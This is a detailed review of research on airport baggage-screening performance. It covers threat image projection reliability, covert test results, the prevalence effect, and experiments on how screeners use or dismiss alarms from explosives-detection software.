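Airports use the same method to test their own screeners. While a screener works, the threat image projection (TIP) system picks a small share of bags, usually 1–4%, and adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to the X-ray image. A screener who suspects something presses a button. If the item was a projection, a message appears at once and the screener inspects the bag again without it. If there was no projection, staff search the bag. The system records each projected item as a hit or a miss, and the screener's score is the share of hits. In the European Union, screeners who score below a set level need extra training, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

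Published scores are fairly high. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average of 88% at one European airport and cite earlier studies with values of about 80% and 90%. For a long time, nobody had tested on a large scale whether such scores reflect an ability to find real weapons.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyses four years of records from another airport, July 2015 to June 2019. The records cover 1,199,838 projected images and 728 screeners. At the airport's projection rate of 2.9%, that corresponds to roughly 41 million bags. The scanners had one or two views and no automated explosives detection, so the screeners were unaided. They rotated between positions about every 20 minutes, so the rates don't cover longer sessions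 at a screen.

The researchers began with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. Luck matters more than one might expect. A screener who finds 88 of 100 projected items could have a true hit rate of anything from about 80% to 93%. To estimate reliability, the researchers split each screener's projected images at random into two halves and checked how well the two scores agreed across all screeners. They then tested an old formula for how reliability grows with the length of a test. If a test has reliability *r* and becomes *k* times as long, the new reliability should be

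*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

The formula fitted the airport's data well. In the first half-year, 93 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Reaching 0.9, which specialists recommend when a score affects someone's job, took 357. By the last half-year, reaching those levels took 189 and 728 images, and no screener had seen 728.

Reliability fell because scores rose. When nearly every screener finds nine items in ten, the test can't distinguish good screeners from very good ones. Screeners may have become more skilled over the four years, or they may have learned to recognize the pictures, at least a tenth of which the airport replaced each year. The data don't show which, and the same uncertainty applies to any airport that cites a rising TIP score as evidence of progress.

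### Do the scores carry over to real objects?

Buser and colleagues compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to get a real prohibited item past the checkpoint in their baggage. Around 470 of the screeners, unaware that they were being tested, found the item in 79% of the tests, a lower rate than with projected images.

Screeners with better TIP scores did better in the covert tests. The odds of finding the item were about 46% higher for each standard deviation of improvement in the score. That puts the hit rate at about 72% for a screener one standard deviation below average, 79% for an average screener, and about 85% for one a standard deviation above. This is decent evidence that TIP ranks screeners in roughly the right order, but the results also show that the score overstates the hit rate. Buser and colleagues say that a screener with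 a TIP score of 90% should not be expected to find 90% of real threats.

The difficulty of the test affected detection more than the screener's skill did. The airport's quality team sorted the tests into three levels of difficulty. For one reference combination of item, checkpoint and scanner, the researchers' model gives detection rates of about 82%, 61% and 35% from the easiest level to the hardest. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the team reviewed each test's difficulty after learning the outcome and may have been inclined to rate missed items as harder. Still, the average of 79% depends partly on which tests the planners chose, and the same screeners would have scored far lower with more hard ones.

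Two of the researchers, Schwaninger and Sterchi, also belong to CASRA, which sells training to airports. The result does not appear biased toward that business, but much of the published evidence on screeners comes from this one network of researchers, and no independent team has yet repeated the study at another airport. An earlier American comparison by Stephen Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert test results in one dataset and no correlation in a second.

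### The trouble with artificial-looking threats

Screeners have long complained that some projected items look fake. A gun may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle among neatly packed objects. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from 14 machines. After correcting for having deliberately included extra missed items, they found a visible fault in 24% of images and an implausible scenario in 26%, with 34% having at least one of these problems. The problems were mostly with loose belongings in trays, where 65% of images had at least one, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases.

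If screeners learn to spot signs that an image is fake, TIP measures the wrong skill and may even train it. Synthetic images raise the same concern for software. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimated the size of the effect for screeners in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. They showed the 600 images to 83 other screeners, with and without the projected item, mixed in with many harmless ones. Items at an odd angle to their surroundings were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers calculate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

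A difference of one percentage point is too small to explain why real items in the other study were harder to find than projected ones. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the items and bags were chosen. A person planning a covert test can decide which item to put in which bag, whereas a computer projects an item into whichever bag comes along.

All these scores come from 2D images, and screeners who work with CT may do better. CASRA (2026) describes an experiment in which screeners detected more bombs in hold baggage with 3D images than with 2D images of the same quality. Their false alarm rate did not change significantly, so they weren't simply flagging more bags. The 3D images helped most with the more difficult bags.

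### Covert tests in the United States

The best-known figures on missed weapons are American. In June 2015 ABC News reported the leaked results of an exercise by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, in which undercover investigators carried mock explosives or banned weapons through TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners therefore stopped about 4% of the attempts. The sample is small, but even a generous allowance for chance puts the true detection rate under those conditions below about 12%.

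The inspector general repeated the exercise in 2017. When ABC asked whether the failure rate was 80%, a source familiar with the classified report said that was in the ballpark. The public summary gives no rate and lists only weaknesses that investigators found in screener performance, equipment and procedures.

These results don't measure how often people miss items in X-ray images. Investigators hid some of the items on their bodies, where no baggage screener would see them. They also knew how checkpoints work and were trying to beat them. A failure could have come from the scanner, the screener, the officer doing the search or the rule that officer was following, and the leaked totals don't separate these causes. The tests do show how far the detection rate can fall when a capable opponent designs the test. By contrast, the European airport's 79% came from tests that its own quality team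 ran on its premises.

Later official reports have focused more on management than on detection. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that TSA's covert testing had improved, but that TSA had not formally resolved any of the nine vulnerabilities entered into its process for fixing them. The public version of the report leaves out the detection rates.

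The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) gives a compliance rate of around 80%, stable since 2010. This rate measures how well airports and others followed the security rules that inspectors checked, including those on access control and cyber security. It is not a detection rate, unlike Buser's 79%. The Commission lists screening among the areas that need work, and found that some countries had not carried out enough tests in all the required areas.

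### Why people miss what they rarely see

Any test of a screener has to include something to find, and how often it appears may change the result. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* on volunteers who looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a rough imitation of a baggage X-ray. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but the volunteers decided more quickly that there was nothing there.

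In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff questioned whether this was a failure to see. When they let volunteers take back their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Apparently people had been pressing "no" out of habit and noticing the tool a moment too late. Wolfe's group replied with harder images of bags, in which volunteers still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. The group's other experiments suggested that people's sensitivity stays about the same, but after enough bags without a target they demand more evidence before saying yes.

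The volunteers were mostly untrained. Wolfe and colleagues tested whether the effect persists after training in a 2013 study of 125 newly trained TSA officers. The officers searched simulated bags in five blocks as part of their final evaluation. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of bags contained a threat, and the officers received no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat, and the computer told the officers whether they were right. The fifth block had the same conditions as the first three.

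The officers found more threats in the fourth block than in the earlier ones, as the volunteers had. They also did better in the fifth block than in the first three, so the effect of a burst of frequent targets seems to last for a while. The fourth block added both feedback and more threats, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The participants were also new to the job, and officers who have spent years screening bags without threats might have a threshold that is harder to shift, or better habits.

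TIP is partly a remedy for this effect, since it gives screeners something to find and tells them at once whether they found it. It also makes the effect hard to measure at work. CASRA estimates that explosives appear in about 1–2% of the images a screener sees, counting projections and covert tests, but real ones almost never appear. As long as screeners can't tell a projection from a real weapon, staying ready for projections should also help them find real weapons. But Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who only ever meet threats through TIP may assume a bag is harmless once the system has told them there was no projection, so they recommend frequent covert tests.

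Software with fixed settings has the advantage that it doesn't become less likely to alarm after scanning many harmless bags. It would lose that advantage if it kept learning in operation. CASRA notes that an APIDS that updates itself at a checkpoint could learn never to alarm, because almost every bag is harmless. All the companies in the 2023 survey said their software would not adapt in operation.

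### Putting the two sets of rates side by side

| Test | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives detection, Standard C2, studies from 2015 and 2018 | 75–90% | 6–20% |
| Explosives detection, C2 with updated algorithms, 2021 | Above 80% | Below 10% |
| APIDS, companies' own figures, 2021–2023 | Above 80%, often above 90% | Almost 0–10% |
| Unaided screeners, projected images | About 80–90% | No figure |
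| Unaided screeners, covert tests at one European airport, 2015–2019 | 79% | No figure |

The apparent similarity in performance between people and software is unreliable, mainly because the table has no false alarm rates for screeners. A screener who finds 85% of prohibited items has a d′ of 3.1 if they stop 2% of harmless bags, well above any C2 machine in the table, but a d′ of 1.9 if they stop 20%, below most of those machines. The TIP system in Buser's study counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags held an oversized bottle or a laptop that should have been in a tray, so screeners were right to send them to a search.

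The targets also differ. An explosives detection system looks for one kind of threat, while a screener's score is an average over several kinds, some much easier to detect than others. A different mix of threats would change that average even if the screener's skill stayed the same. A vendor's claim that its software is at least as good as a human operator is therefore hard to judge without knowing which items were tested, whose bags they were in, and how many false alarms the software and the operator each produced.

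Comparisons within a row are safer. An airport can use TIP to compare groups of screeners, or the same group before and after training, provided the pictures stay equally hard and unfamiliar. A manufacturer can run two versions of an algorithm on the same scans. To compare software with people fairly, both must screen the same bags, and someone must open the bags to check what is inside. A Chinese airport has come closest to doing this.

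Even a fair comparison would leave open how much a screener adds to the machine, because average error rates don't show how often both miss the same items.

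## Experiments on alarms: do screeners act on the correct ones?

The share of correct alarms that screeners accept, *c* in the earlier formulas, determines how many detections an airport loses by letting screeners dismiss alarms. Airports can hardly measure this share in daily work, because when a screener dismisses a correct alarm, the bag goes on to the aircraft and nobody learns of the mistake. Researchers measure it in simulators, where they know what every bag contains.

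### Dismissing alarms or searching every alarmed bag

In 2018, *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* compared screening with no software, with explosives alarms that the screener could dismiss on screen, and with automated decisions. The participants were professional screeners at two international airports who differed in experience and familiarity with such software.

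Screeners and software together detected explosives best under automated decision. The false alarm rate was slightly higher, but the researchers considered it workable at a checkpoint.

The alarms helped screeners with less than a year on the job find substantially more of both the easier and the harder explosive items. Experienced screeners already found the easier ones without help, so the alarms improved their detection only of the harder ones.

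If detection rises when screeners can no longer dismiss alarms, they must have been dismissing correct ones. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019) confirms this. Screeners in the study tended to ignore many alarms, and sometimes could not distinguish harder-to-identify explosives from harmless material. Screeners who have stopped trusting the machine may trust it again if it raises fewer false alarms, but those who study the marked area and see nothing wrong need better training or a test that doesn't depend on visual inspection.

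### Three aids and 122 screeners

The 2018 study used single-view images, and aviation authorities wanted to know whether screeners would ignore as many alarms on multi-view machines, which were more common at airports. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested this with 122 professional screeners in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. (Hügli's name is spelled Huegli in the 2022 study mentioned earlier.) The screeners searched simulated cabin bags for guns, knives and explosives, while red frames marked possible explosives. The reported share of correct alarms suggests that roughly 8–9% of the images contained explosives.

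The researchers simulated three aids. A high-alarm aid resembled the machines then in use. A low-alarm aid missed more explosives but raised a quarter as many false alarms. A part-time aid imitated an airport that uses the high-alarm software on a quarter of bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk. The d′ and accuracy values in the table are calculated from the miss and false-alarm rates, with explosives in 9% of images.

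| Aid | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Accuracy | Positive predictive value | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-alarm | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 81% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Low-alarm | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 92% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Part-time | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 88% | 0.3 | 32% |

With the high-alarm aid, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on the harder explosive items. The machine alone would have found 86 of every 100 such items, but the screeners' dismissals reduced that to about 43. Even if screeners had found all 14 items the machine missed, the total would have been only about 57.

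According to CASRA's account of the experiment, the low-alarm aid had a hit rate of only 60%, and screeners using it detected less than that share of the harder items.

The team found 79% to 88% of the easier explosive items whichever aid it had, although the part-time aid marked only about a fifth of them. Screeners were confident about these items and mostly found them on their own. An explosives alarm is therefore most useful on the harder items, but screeners overrule it most often on those items.

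The screeners accepted correct alarms more often than false ones, a pattern that Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) found again with other screeners in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. The original screeners also cleared most of the high-alarm aid's false alarms, so screeners and aid together had a false alarm rate only slightly higher than that of screeners with no aid. On-screen resolution therefore does work for an airport that uses it to avoid needless searches.

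### Why positive predictive value matters more than accuracy

A screener who sees a red frame needs to know the positive predictive value, which is how often such frames are correct. Accuracy depends mostly on how often the machine correctly raises no alarm for harmless bags, so a machine that never alarmed would have been 91% accurate in this experiment, better than two of the three aids.

The differences in compliance fit this explanation. The low-alarm aid was only about four percentage points more accurate than the part-time aid, but compliance with it was 16 points higher. The part-time and high-alarm aids both had a positive predictive value of 0.3, and compliance with them differed by only four points, although their accuracy differed by more than seven. Three aids are limited evidence for a rule, and ranking them by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by compliance. But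 other research also finds that people follow alarms more when a larger share of them are correct. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of software that looks for mines in sonar data, cites evidence that operators are especially sensitive to positive predictive value when targets are rare.

Sensitivity still matters for detecting the harder items. The high-alarm and low-alarm aids, which had the same d′, both substantially improved detection of these items, but the part-time aid, which had a much lower d′, did not.

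Compliance figures are easy to over-interpret. If 30% of a machine's alarms are correct, a perfect screener would accept only those and have a compliance of exactly 30%. The real screeners scored almost the same while missing many explosives. Compliance also rises with positive predictive value, even if screeners' trust doesn't change. Suppose a screener ignores the frames and flags 70% of bags with explosives and 10% of harmless ones. Compliance would be 28% at a positive predictive value of 0.3 and 40% at 0.5. This effect could explain much of the measured rise from about 30% to 48%.

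The false alarms are better evidence of a cry-wolf effect. The high-alarm aid produced four times as many as the low-alarm aid, yet the team's false alarm rate was similar with both. Screeners must have dismissed a larger share of the aid's false alarms when these were common. They apparently became more sceptical, and so dismissed some correct alarms too. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the same pattern in other safety work, where designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, and people then respond to alarms more slowly and less often.

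### How much of the possible gain people lose

People also make poor use of advice from machines that are nearly always right, so disbelief in alarms can't be the whole explanation. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) asked participants to say whether coloured X-ray images of bags contained a knife, both with and without a decision aid. The aid was correct 93% of the time and gave its verdict in words. The three experiments varied when the verdict appeared, how certain the target was and how often a target was present.

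The researchers then compared the results with several statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions. Performance was similar in all three experiments and was closest to the least efficient model, in which a person who disagrees with the aid defers to it half the time.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) gives formulas for a team in which the person and the aid keep any answer they agree on and settle disagreements by coin flip. The team's hit rate and false alarm rate are then the averages of the person's and the aid's rates, so the team does worse than the aid alone whenever the aid is the better judge.

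How much people lose depends on how good they are without the aid. The table shows what several ways of using the advice would give for someone who is right 80% of the time unaided, if the person and the aid make independent errors and each is as good at spotting a knife as at clearing a harmless bag. The last row uses Meyer and Kuchar's formula for an aid that answers only yes or no.

| Use of the 93%-reliable aid | Correct answers | d′ | Share of possible gain in d′ |
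|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 80% | 1.7 | 0% |
| Flip a coin over disagreements | 86.5% | 2.2 | 35% |
| Give way in 93% of disagreements | 92% | 2.8 | 76% |
| Always follow it | 93% | 3.0 | 85% |
| Combine both judgments ideally | 94% | 3.2 | 100% |

The coin-flip strategy loses about two-thirds of the possible gain. The loss is about 61% for someone who is right 70% of the time without the aid, and about 83% for someone who is right 90% of the time. Always following the aid would have been much better than what people did, and close to the ideal.

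This advice suits the experiment better than an airport. The percentages count both kinds of error equally, and a screener who always follows the aid will never find anything it misses.

The model matches the participants' results but doesn't show how they made their decisions. They probably didn't decide by mental coin flip, and *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* suggests they used a mixture of strategies. People also use aids inefficiently in tasks other than baggage screening. Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, again with a 93%-reliable aid, and performance was close to the two least efficient of seven models. Showing people how strong the aid's evidence was made no difference. Boskemper and colleagues found that people used the aid even less efficiently with X-ray images than with the dots.

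### False alarms that look like weapons

Some false alarms are easier to dismiss than others. A screener can see the mistake at once if the software marks a pair of socks as a gun, but has to work out what the object is if it has roughly the outline of a gun.

*Some cues are more equal than others* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2020) tested two kinds of false alarm with 120 psychology students. Each student judged 256 grey-scale images, half of which contained a gun or knife. The aid was right either 72% or 91% of the time. For half of the students, its false alarms marked objects shaped somewhat like a weapon (plausible alarms), and for the others, they marked objects with a quite different shape.

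Students who got plausible false alarms did worse, with an average d′ of 2.14, compared with 2.57 for those who got implausible ones. The aid's reliability made a smaller difference, with an average d′ of 2.23 for the less reliable aid and 2.48 for the more reliable one. By the study's formulas, the averages correspond to a student hit rate of about 90% and a false alarm rate of 20% with plausible alarms, compared with 87% and 7% with implausible ones. Plausible alarms therefore mainly led students to reject more harmless bags.

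Compliance was 79% with plausible false alarms and 70% with implausible ones. (The paper's abstract wrongly states the reverse.) Here too, high compliance was a bad sign, because the extra agreement was mostly with mistakes.

As developers improve shape recognition, the absurd false alarms should disappear first, and the remaining ones will look more like weapons. Screeners will find each of these harder to dismiss correctly, so their errors may not fall in proportion to the false alarm rate. An improved machine would also raise fewer of them, but both groups in the experiment got the same number, so the study doesn't show whether having fewer false alarms would make up for each being harder to dismiss.

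Students also underestimated the aid. Those with the 91% aid put its reliability at about 71% on average, and those with the 72% aid put it at about 62%. As a remedy, the researchers told half of the students that the software can mistake a harmless object for a similar-looking weapon. Detection didn't improve, and these students took slightly longer to respond when a weapon was present. The explanation was short and included no examples, so a proper training course might do better.

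### Graded alarms in a simulated subway

A yes-or-no alarm doesn't show the software's confidence level, which screeners could in theory use to decide which alarms to examine for longer. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this idea in a simulation of Chinese subway baggage checks in which 30% of the images contained a prohibited item.

One version of the aid labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe". A graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. A third version, which Zhou calls automated decision and this report calls alarm-only viewing, hid the images that the software judged safe and left the participant to check the rest. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and each participant used all three versions at one of these reliability levels.

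With the yes-or-no alarm, the team's d′ was higher than the machine's by about 70% with the poorest machine, 41% with the middle one and 11% with the best. The graded alarm did about as well with the two poorer machines. With the best machine it did much worse, and the team's d′ was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the machine alone.

Zhou's explanation is that the extra labels add little when the software is nearly always right, and give people more chances to second-guess good advice. But participants who read the labels carefully should have gained from them, because the advice was more reliable under some labels than others. In the 90% condition, "Danger" was set to be correct for 24 of 27 bags, but "Warning" for only three of seven. Two of the nine bags marked "Possible safe" contained a prohibited item, compared with one of the 57 marked "Safe".

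The study is too small to be conclusive. Zhou analysed 18 graduate students, six at each level of reliability, so one or two confused people could have produced the drop. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, although such a study should measure how often that happens. The exclusion may partly explain why the results with the yes-or-no alarm are so much better than those of Boskemper and colleagues. Zhou estimates that most participants had a d′ of about 2 without help. If so, they could have reached at most about 3.0 with the 90% machine, and they reached 2.8. Zhou also told participants how reliable the aid was, which may have helped them use it.

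Participants with the 90% machine gave the highest trust ratings to the version that hid the "safe" images. Those ratings are weak evidence of whether hiding the images is wise, because one in ten prohibited items was among them, where nobody could find it. Zhou left this version out of the comparison of detection performance because the participants were no longer judging the same set of images.

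### From a simulator to a checkpoint

These experiments differ from an airport most in how often prohibited items appear. Prohibited items were in 50% of the students' images in the plausibility study and in 30% of Zhou's. Even the 8–9% for explosives in the study by Hügli and colleagues is several times the share screeners see at work, which is 1–2% even with projected images and covert tests included.

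At that rate, only 4–8% of the high-alarm aid's alarms would be correct, instead of 30%. Even if its false alarm rate fell to 5% with the same 86% hit rate, only 15–26% of alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct when 2% of images contain explosives, the false alarm rate would have to be below 1.8%. If people comply less when fewer alarms are correct, the experiments probably understate how many correct alarms screeners would dismiss at work.

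Other differences could push the result either way. Participants in a simulator know that they are being tested and that no aircraft depends on their answers. Real screeners have more reason to be careful, but they also have passengers waiting. The experiment on alarm plausibility took place in a single session and Zhou's lasted about 45 minutes, while working screeners may see false alarms for years. A search shows them when they have accepted a false alarm, but they never find out when they have dismissed a correct one.

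Students are a poor substitute for screeners in testing how well people judge a framed object. Someone who has seen thousands of bags should recognise more harmless objects, and the 2018 study found that even among professionals, experience changed how much an aid helped. The student experiments are more useful for showing general habits, such as underestimating a good machine. The studies by Hügli and colleagues and by Hättenschwiler's team are a better guide to the size of the effect at an airport. Both come from the same Swiss research network, but Boskemper's experiments give some independent support, because their participants also made poor use of correct advice, though in a different task.

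### Should every alarmed bag go to a search?

Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions whenever fewer than half of the alarms are correct. According to CASRA's account, screeners should be told to send every alarmed bag to a secondary search. The share of correct alarms almost never reaches half at real checkpoints, so the advice would apply nearly everywhere. Huegli and colleagues repeated the recommendation in 2022 and 2025. An airport can also send alarmed bags to secondary search automatically, so that the rule doesn't depend on screeners following it.

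Automated decision could greatly improve detection. In the 2020 experiment, screeners with the high-alarm aid could have found at most about 57% of the harder explosive items. With automated decision, the low-alarm aid alone would have stopped 60% of them, and screeners checking the remaining bags would have found more. An airport might therefore do better with a less sensitive machine that screeners cannot overrule than with a more sensitive one that they often overrule. Screeners would still have to check the images without an alarm, because the low-alarm aid would otherwise let 40% of explosives through, including many that a screener would easily have spotted.

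The amount of extra work depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. In an invented example, a lane handles 400 bags an hour and each search takes two minutes. At a false alarm rate of 20%, the lane has 80 needless searches an hour, enough to keep nearly three officers busy. At 5%, it has 20, which take one officer 40 minutes. Officers must also search bags with suspected weapons or forbidden liquids. If bags arrive faster than officers can search them, the side track fills up and passengers wait.

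The claim that airports can search 5% of bags without extra staff comes from a computer simulation by Sterchi and Schwaninger, described in CASRA's *Science & Security March 2018* (2018). They simulated an hour of screening 200 times for each of 192 combinations of the machine's false alarm rate, the screeners' experience and the time it takes to test a bag for traces of explosive. A live trial of the same size would have taken about six years. The model's settings came from an experiment with screeners and an analysis of their work. But according to the newsletter, security staff often change procedures on the job to make them quicker, which a simulation can miss. An airport should therefore try the rule on one lane before relying on the 5% figure.

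The extra searches can also be compared with the number of explosives they stop. If one bag in a million contains a real explosive, the machine has an 86% hit rate and screeners would dismiss half of its correct alarms, automated decision stops 0.43 more explosives per million bags. With a 5% false alarm rate, this takes up to 50,000 extra searches, or about 116,000 for each additional explosive stopped. At two minutes per search, that is nearly 3,900 hours of work per explosive. With a 20% false alarm rate, it is about 15,500 hours. Since a bomb on an aircraft could kill hundreds of people, many authorities would accept the first figure and perhaps the second. However, the true prevalence of explosives is probably far lower than one in a million, which would make the hours per explosive proportionately higher. These figures also leave out the benefit of deterrence.

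It is reasonable for countries to let screeners resolve alarms on screen if their machines still raise many false alarms, and they may be able to improve how screeners do it. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, examined a set protocol for judging alarms on screen and concluded that it could further improve detection with 3D images. CASRA recommends training screeners to recognise that some explosives look much like harmless material, and sending a bag to search if they can't resolve the alarm. This is worth doing wherever screeners can dismiss alarms, but there is no good evidence yet that it would get them to act on most of the correct alarms they now ignore. In 2019 CASRA noted that nobody had investigated whether 3D images of cabin bags help screeners tell the harder items from harmless material, and that observations at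 airports suggested the difficulty remained.

On this evidence, automated decision is better for explosives alarms when the false alarm rate is around 5% or lower. At 20%, an airport would do better to change the machine or its threshold first, if it is allowed to. The evidence doesn't apply directly to guns and knives, because a screener can often see that an object the machine has framed is harmless.

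Automated decision still relies on an officer to find the explosive in the bag, a weakness that has had little attention. All these experiments end when the bag goes to search, and they count any bag that contains an explosive as a detection. At a real checkpoint, the officer will have opened thousands of bags after false alarms. This could make officers careless, just as repeated false alarms make screeners careless. Testing for traces of explosive gives the officer new evidence, which is an advantage over looking at the same image again, but only if the officer takes the sample properly every time.

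## Experiments on machine misses: do screeners find what the software overlooked?

Searching every alarmed bag does not find the threats the machine missed; only a screener who looks at the images can. Earlier examples assumed that screeners find a quarter of these threats (*m*, the catch rate on machine misses). In experiments, professional screeners have found from 18% to more than 70% of them.

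Automation bias would lower *m*. Psychologists call it an omission error when a screener passes a prohibited item because the machine raised no alarm. But screeners also miss items that are hard to see, and they would miss those without the software. To show automation bias, an experiment has to compare what people miss when the machine raises no alarm with what they miss when working unaided.

### The 2022 experiment

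In the most direct test, a 2022 study, Huegli and colleagues recruited 100 certified screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 98. Each screener judged 384 multi-view images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Explosives appeared in 16 of the images, guns in 16 and knives in 16.

Experts simulated the aid by drawing red frames by hand on 12 of the 16 explosives (a hit rate of 75%) and on 34 harmless images (a false alarm rate of 9%). They put no frames on images with guns or knives. One group of screeners saw easier images without the aid, a second saw the same images with it, and a third saw harder images with it. The researchers told screeners the aid's hit and false alarm rates beforehand and gave them 56 practice images with feedback.

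The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Measure | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms accepted (*c*) | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Unmarked explosives found (*m*) | 40% | 18% |
| Harmless images without a frame flagged | 9% | 3% |
| Explosives found by screener and aid together | 54% | 39% |
| Explosives found if every alarmed bag is stopped and screeners check the rest | 85% | 80% |

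Screeners missed 60% of the unmarked explosives in the easier images and 82% in the harder ones. In both kinds of image, screeners using the aid found far fewer explosives than the 75% the aid marked on its own.

Most of that loss came from dismissed alarms. Even if screeners had found every unmarked explosive, the team would have reached only 69% with the easier images and 60% with the harder ones. Under automated decision, the screeners' catch rates for unmarked explosives would have raised detection above the machine's alone by ten percentage points with the easier images and about five with the harder ones.

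An airport could have got about the same gain by lowering the aid's alarm threshold. For the easier images, stopping every bag the aid flagged and having screeners check the rest would find 85% of the explosives, with a false alarm rate of about 17%. An aid with the same d′ of 2.0 and a lower threshold would find 85% with a false alarm rate of about 16%. For the harder images, both methods find 80% with a false alarm rate of about 12%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the screeners, who must have flagged some harmless bags because they were also looking for guns and knives.

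### What the unaided group missed

Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners relied too much on the software and so missed most of the explosives it did not mark. A miss supports that conclusion only if the same screener would have found the item without the software. The group that worked without it provides a rough check.

The paper shows the unaided group's hit rate for explosives only in a chart, but reports that it was significantly lower than the aided group's rate on the same images. The aided group found about 54%, so the unaided group must have missed more than 46%. If the four unmarked explosives were about as hard to detect as the other 12, screeners would have missed more than 46 in every 100 of them without the aid. The aid can then account for fewer than 14 of the 60 misses per 100. The true number is probably smaller still, and could be zero, because a difference between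 groups of roughly 30 people has to be fairly large to be statistically significant.

This estimate depends heavily on which four items were left unmarked. The experts placed the frames by hand, so everyone in an aided group presumably had the same four. Each group's four images were split evenly between two types of item, and screeners missed 83% of one type and 60% of the other. Replacing a single image could have changed the overall result considerably. The published margin of error for the 60%, from 54% to 66%, seems to reflect differences between screeners, not the choice of images. The aid did more harm than the estimate suggests if the experts happened to leave unusually easy items unmarked, and less if they left unusually hard ones.

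No group screened the harder images unaided, so nobody knows how much of the 82% is due to the aid. The difficulty of the images seems to explain much of it, because screeners dismissed 54% of the correct alarms in them even though a frame showed where to look. Some may have dismissed the frame out of habit, but they accepted correct alarms far more often than false ones, so they were evidently judging what was inside. People who often fail to recognise a framed explosive are unlikely to do better without the frame.

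Screeners who miss more unmarked explosives with the aid than an unaided person would are also not always making a mistake. Only four of the 338 images without a frame contained an explosive. Under the contingent-criterion model described earlier, a screener using this aid should require 3.6 times as much evidence of an explosive when there is no frame as when working without an aid. Even someone who used the aid perfectly would therefore miss a few more of the explosives it failed to mark, in exchange for fewer false alarms. Screeners would be relying on the aid too much if they raised their threshold beyond that, and the experiment can't show whether they did.

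Huegli and colleagues partly accept this point. They describe the screeners' reliance as rational for most images and argue that it was not complacency, by which they mean that screeners had stopped paying attention. Screeners passed 91% of the harmless unframed images in the easier set but only 60% of the unframed explosives, so they must have been looking at the images.

Screeners who saw the harder images flagged fewer bags of every kind, with or without a frame. They may have become more cautious about flagging, or the explosives may have been harder to distinguish from ordinary contents. The published rates don't show which, because the answer depends on the measure of sensitivity. For unframed explosives versus harmless bags, d′ was 1.1 with the easier images and 1.0 with the harder ones. The two groups were almost equally good at telling them apart by this measure, which suggests caution.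 The corresponding values of d_a are 0.5 and almost zero, if the evidence from bags with explosives is assumed to be twice as spread out as the evidence from harmless bags. This suggests that screeners who saw the harder images were close to guessing.

### A later experiment with a much higher catch rate

In 2025, Huegli and colleagues published an experiment with a similar aid in which screeners found most of the explosives the aid had not marked. They tested 112 professional screeners and analysed 99, leaving out six who didn't finish and seven with unusually low detection rates. Each screener judged 534 images. The images contained 64 explosives, and the aid marked 48, so its hit rate was again 75%.

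Screeners and the aid together found 90%, 92% and 93% of the explosives in the three groups. To reach those totals, screeners must have found at least 60% to 72% of the explosives the aid missed, depending on the group, and more if they dismissed any correct alarms. They must also have accepted at least 87% to 91% of the correct alarms, compared with 58% and 46% in the 2022 experiment.

The results fit better with a difference in difficulty between the two experiments than with screeners deferring to the machine whenever it raised no alarm. If they had deferred, they should have missed most of the unmarked explosives in both experiments. The researchers attribute the high catch rate in 2025 to training, in which screeners learn to recognise explosives of the kind used that year. They had described the 2022 items as very difficult.

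Explosives were also more common in the 2025 experiment, appearing in 12% of the images compared with about 4% in 2022. In 2025, 60% of the aid's alarms correctly marked an explosive, compared with 26% in 2022. The 2025 experiment left out the seven weakest screeners, which will have raised its results slightly. It also had no unaided group, so the aid could have caused some of the remaining misses.

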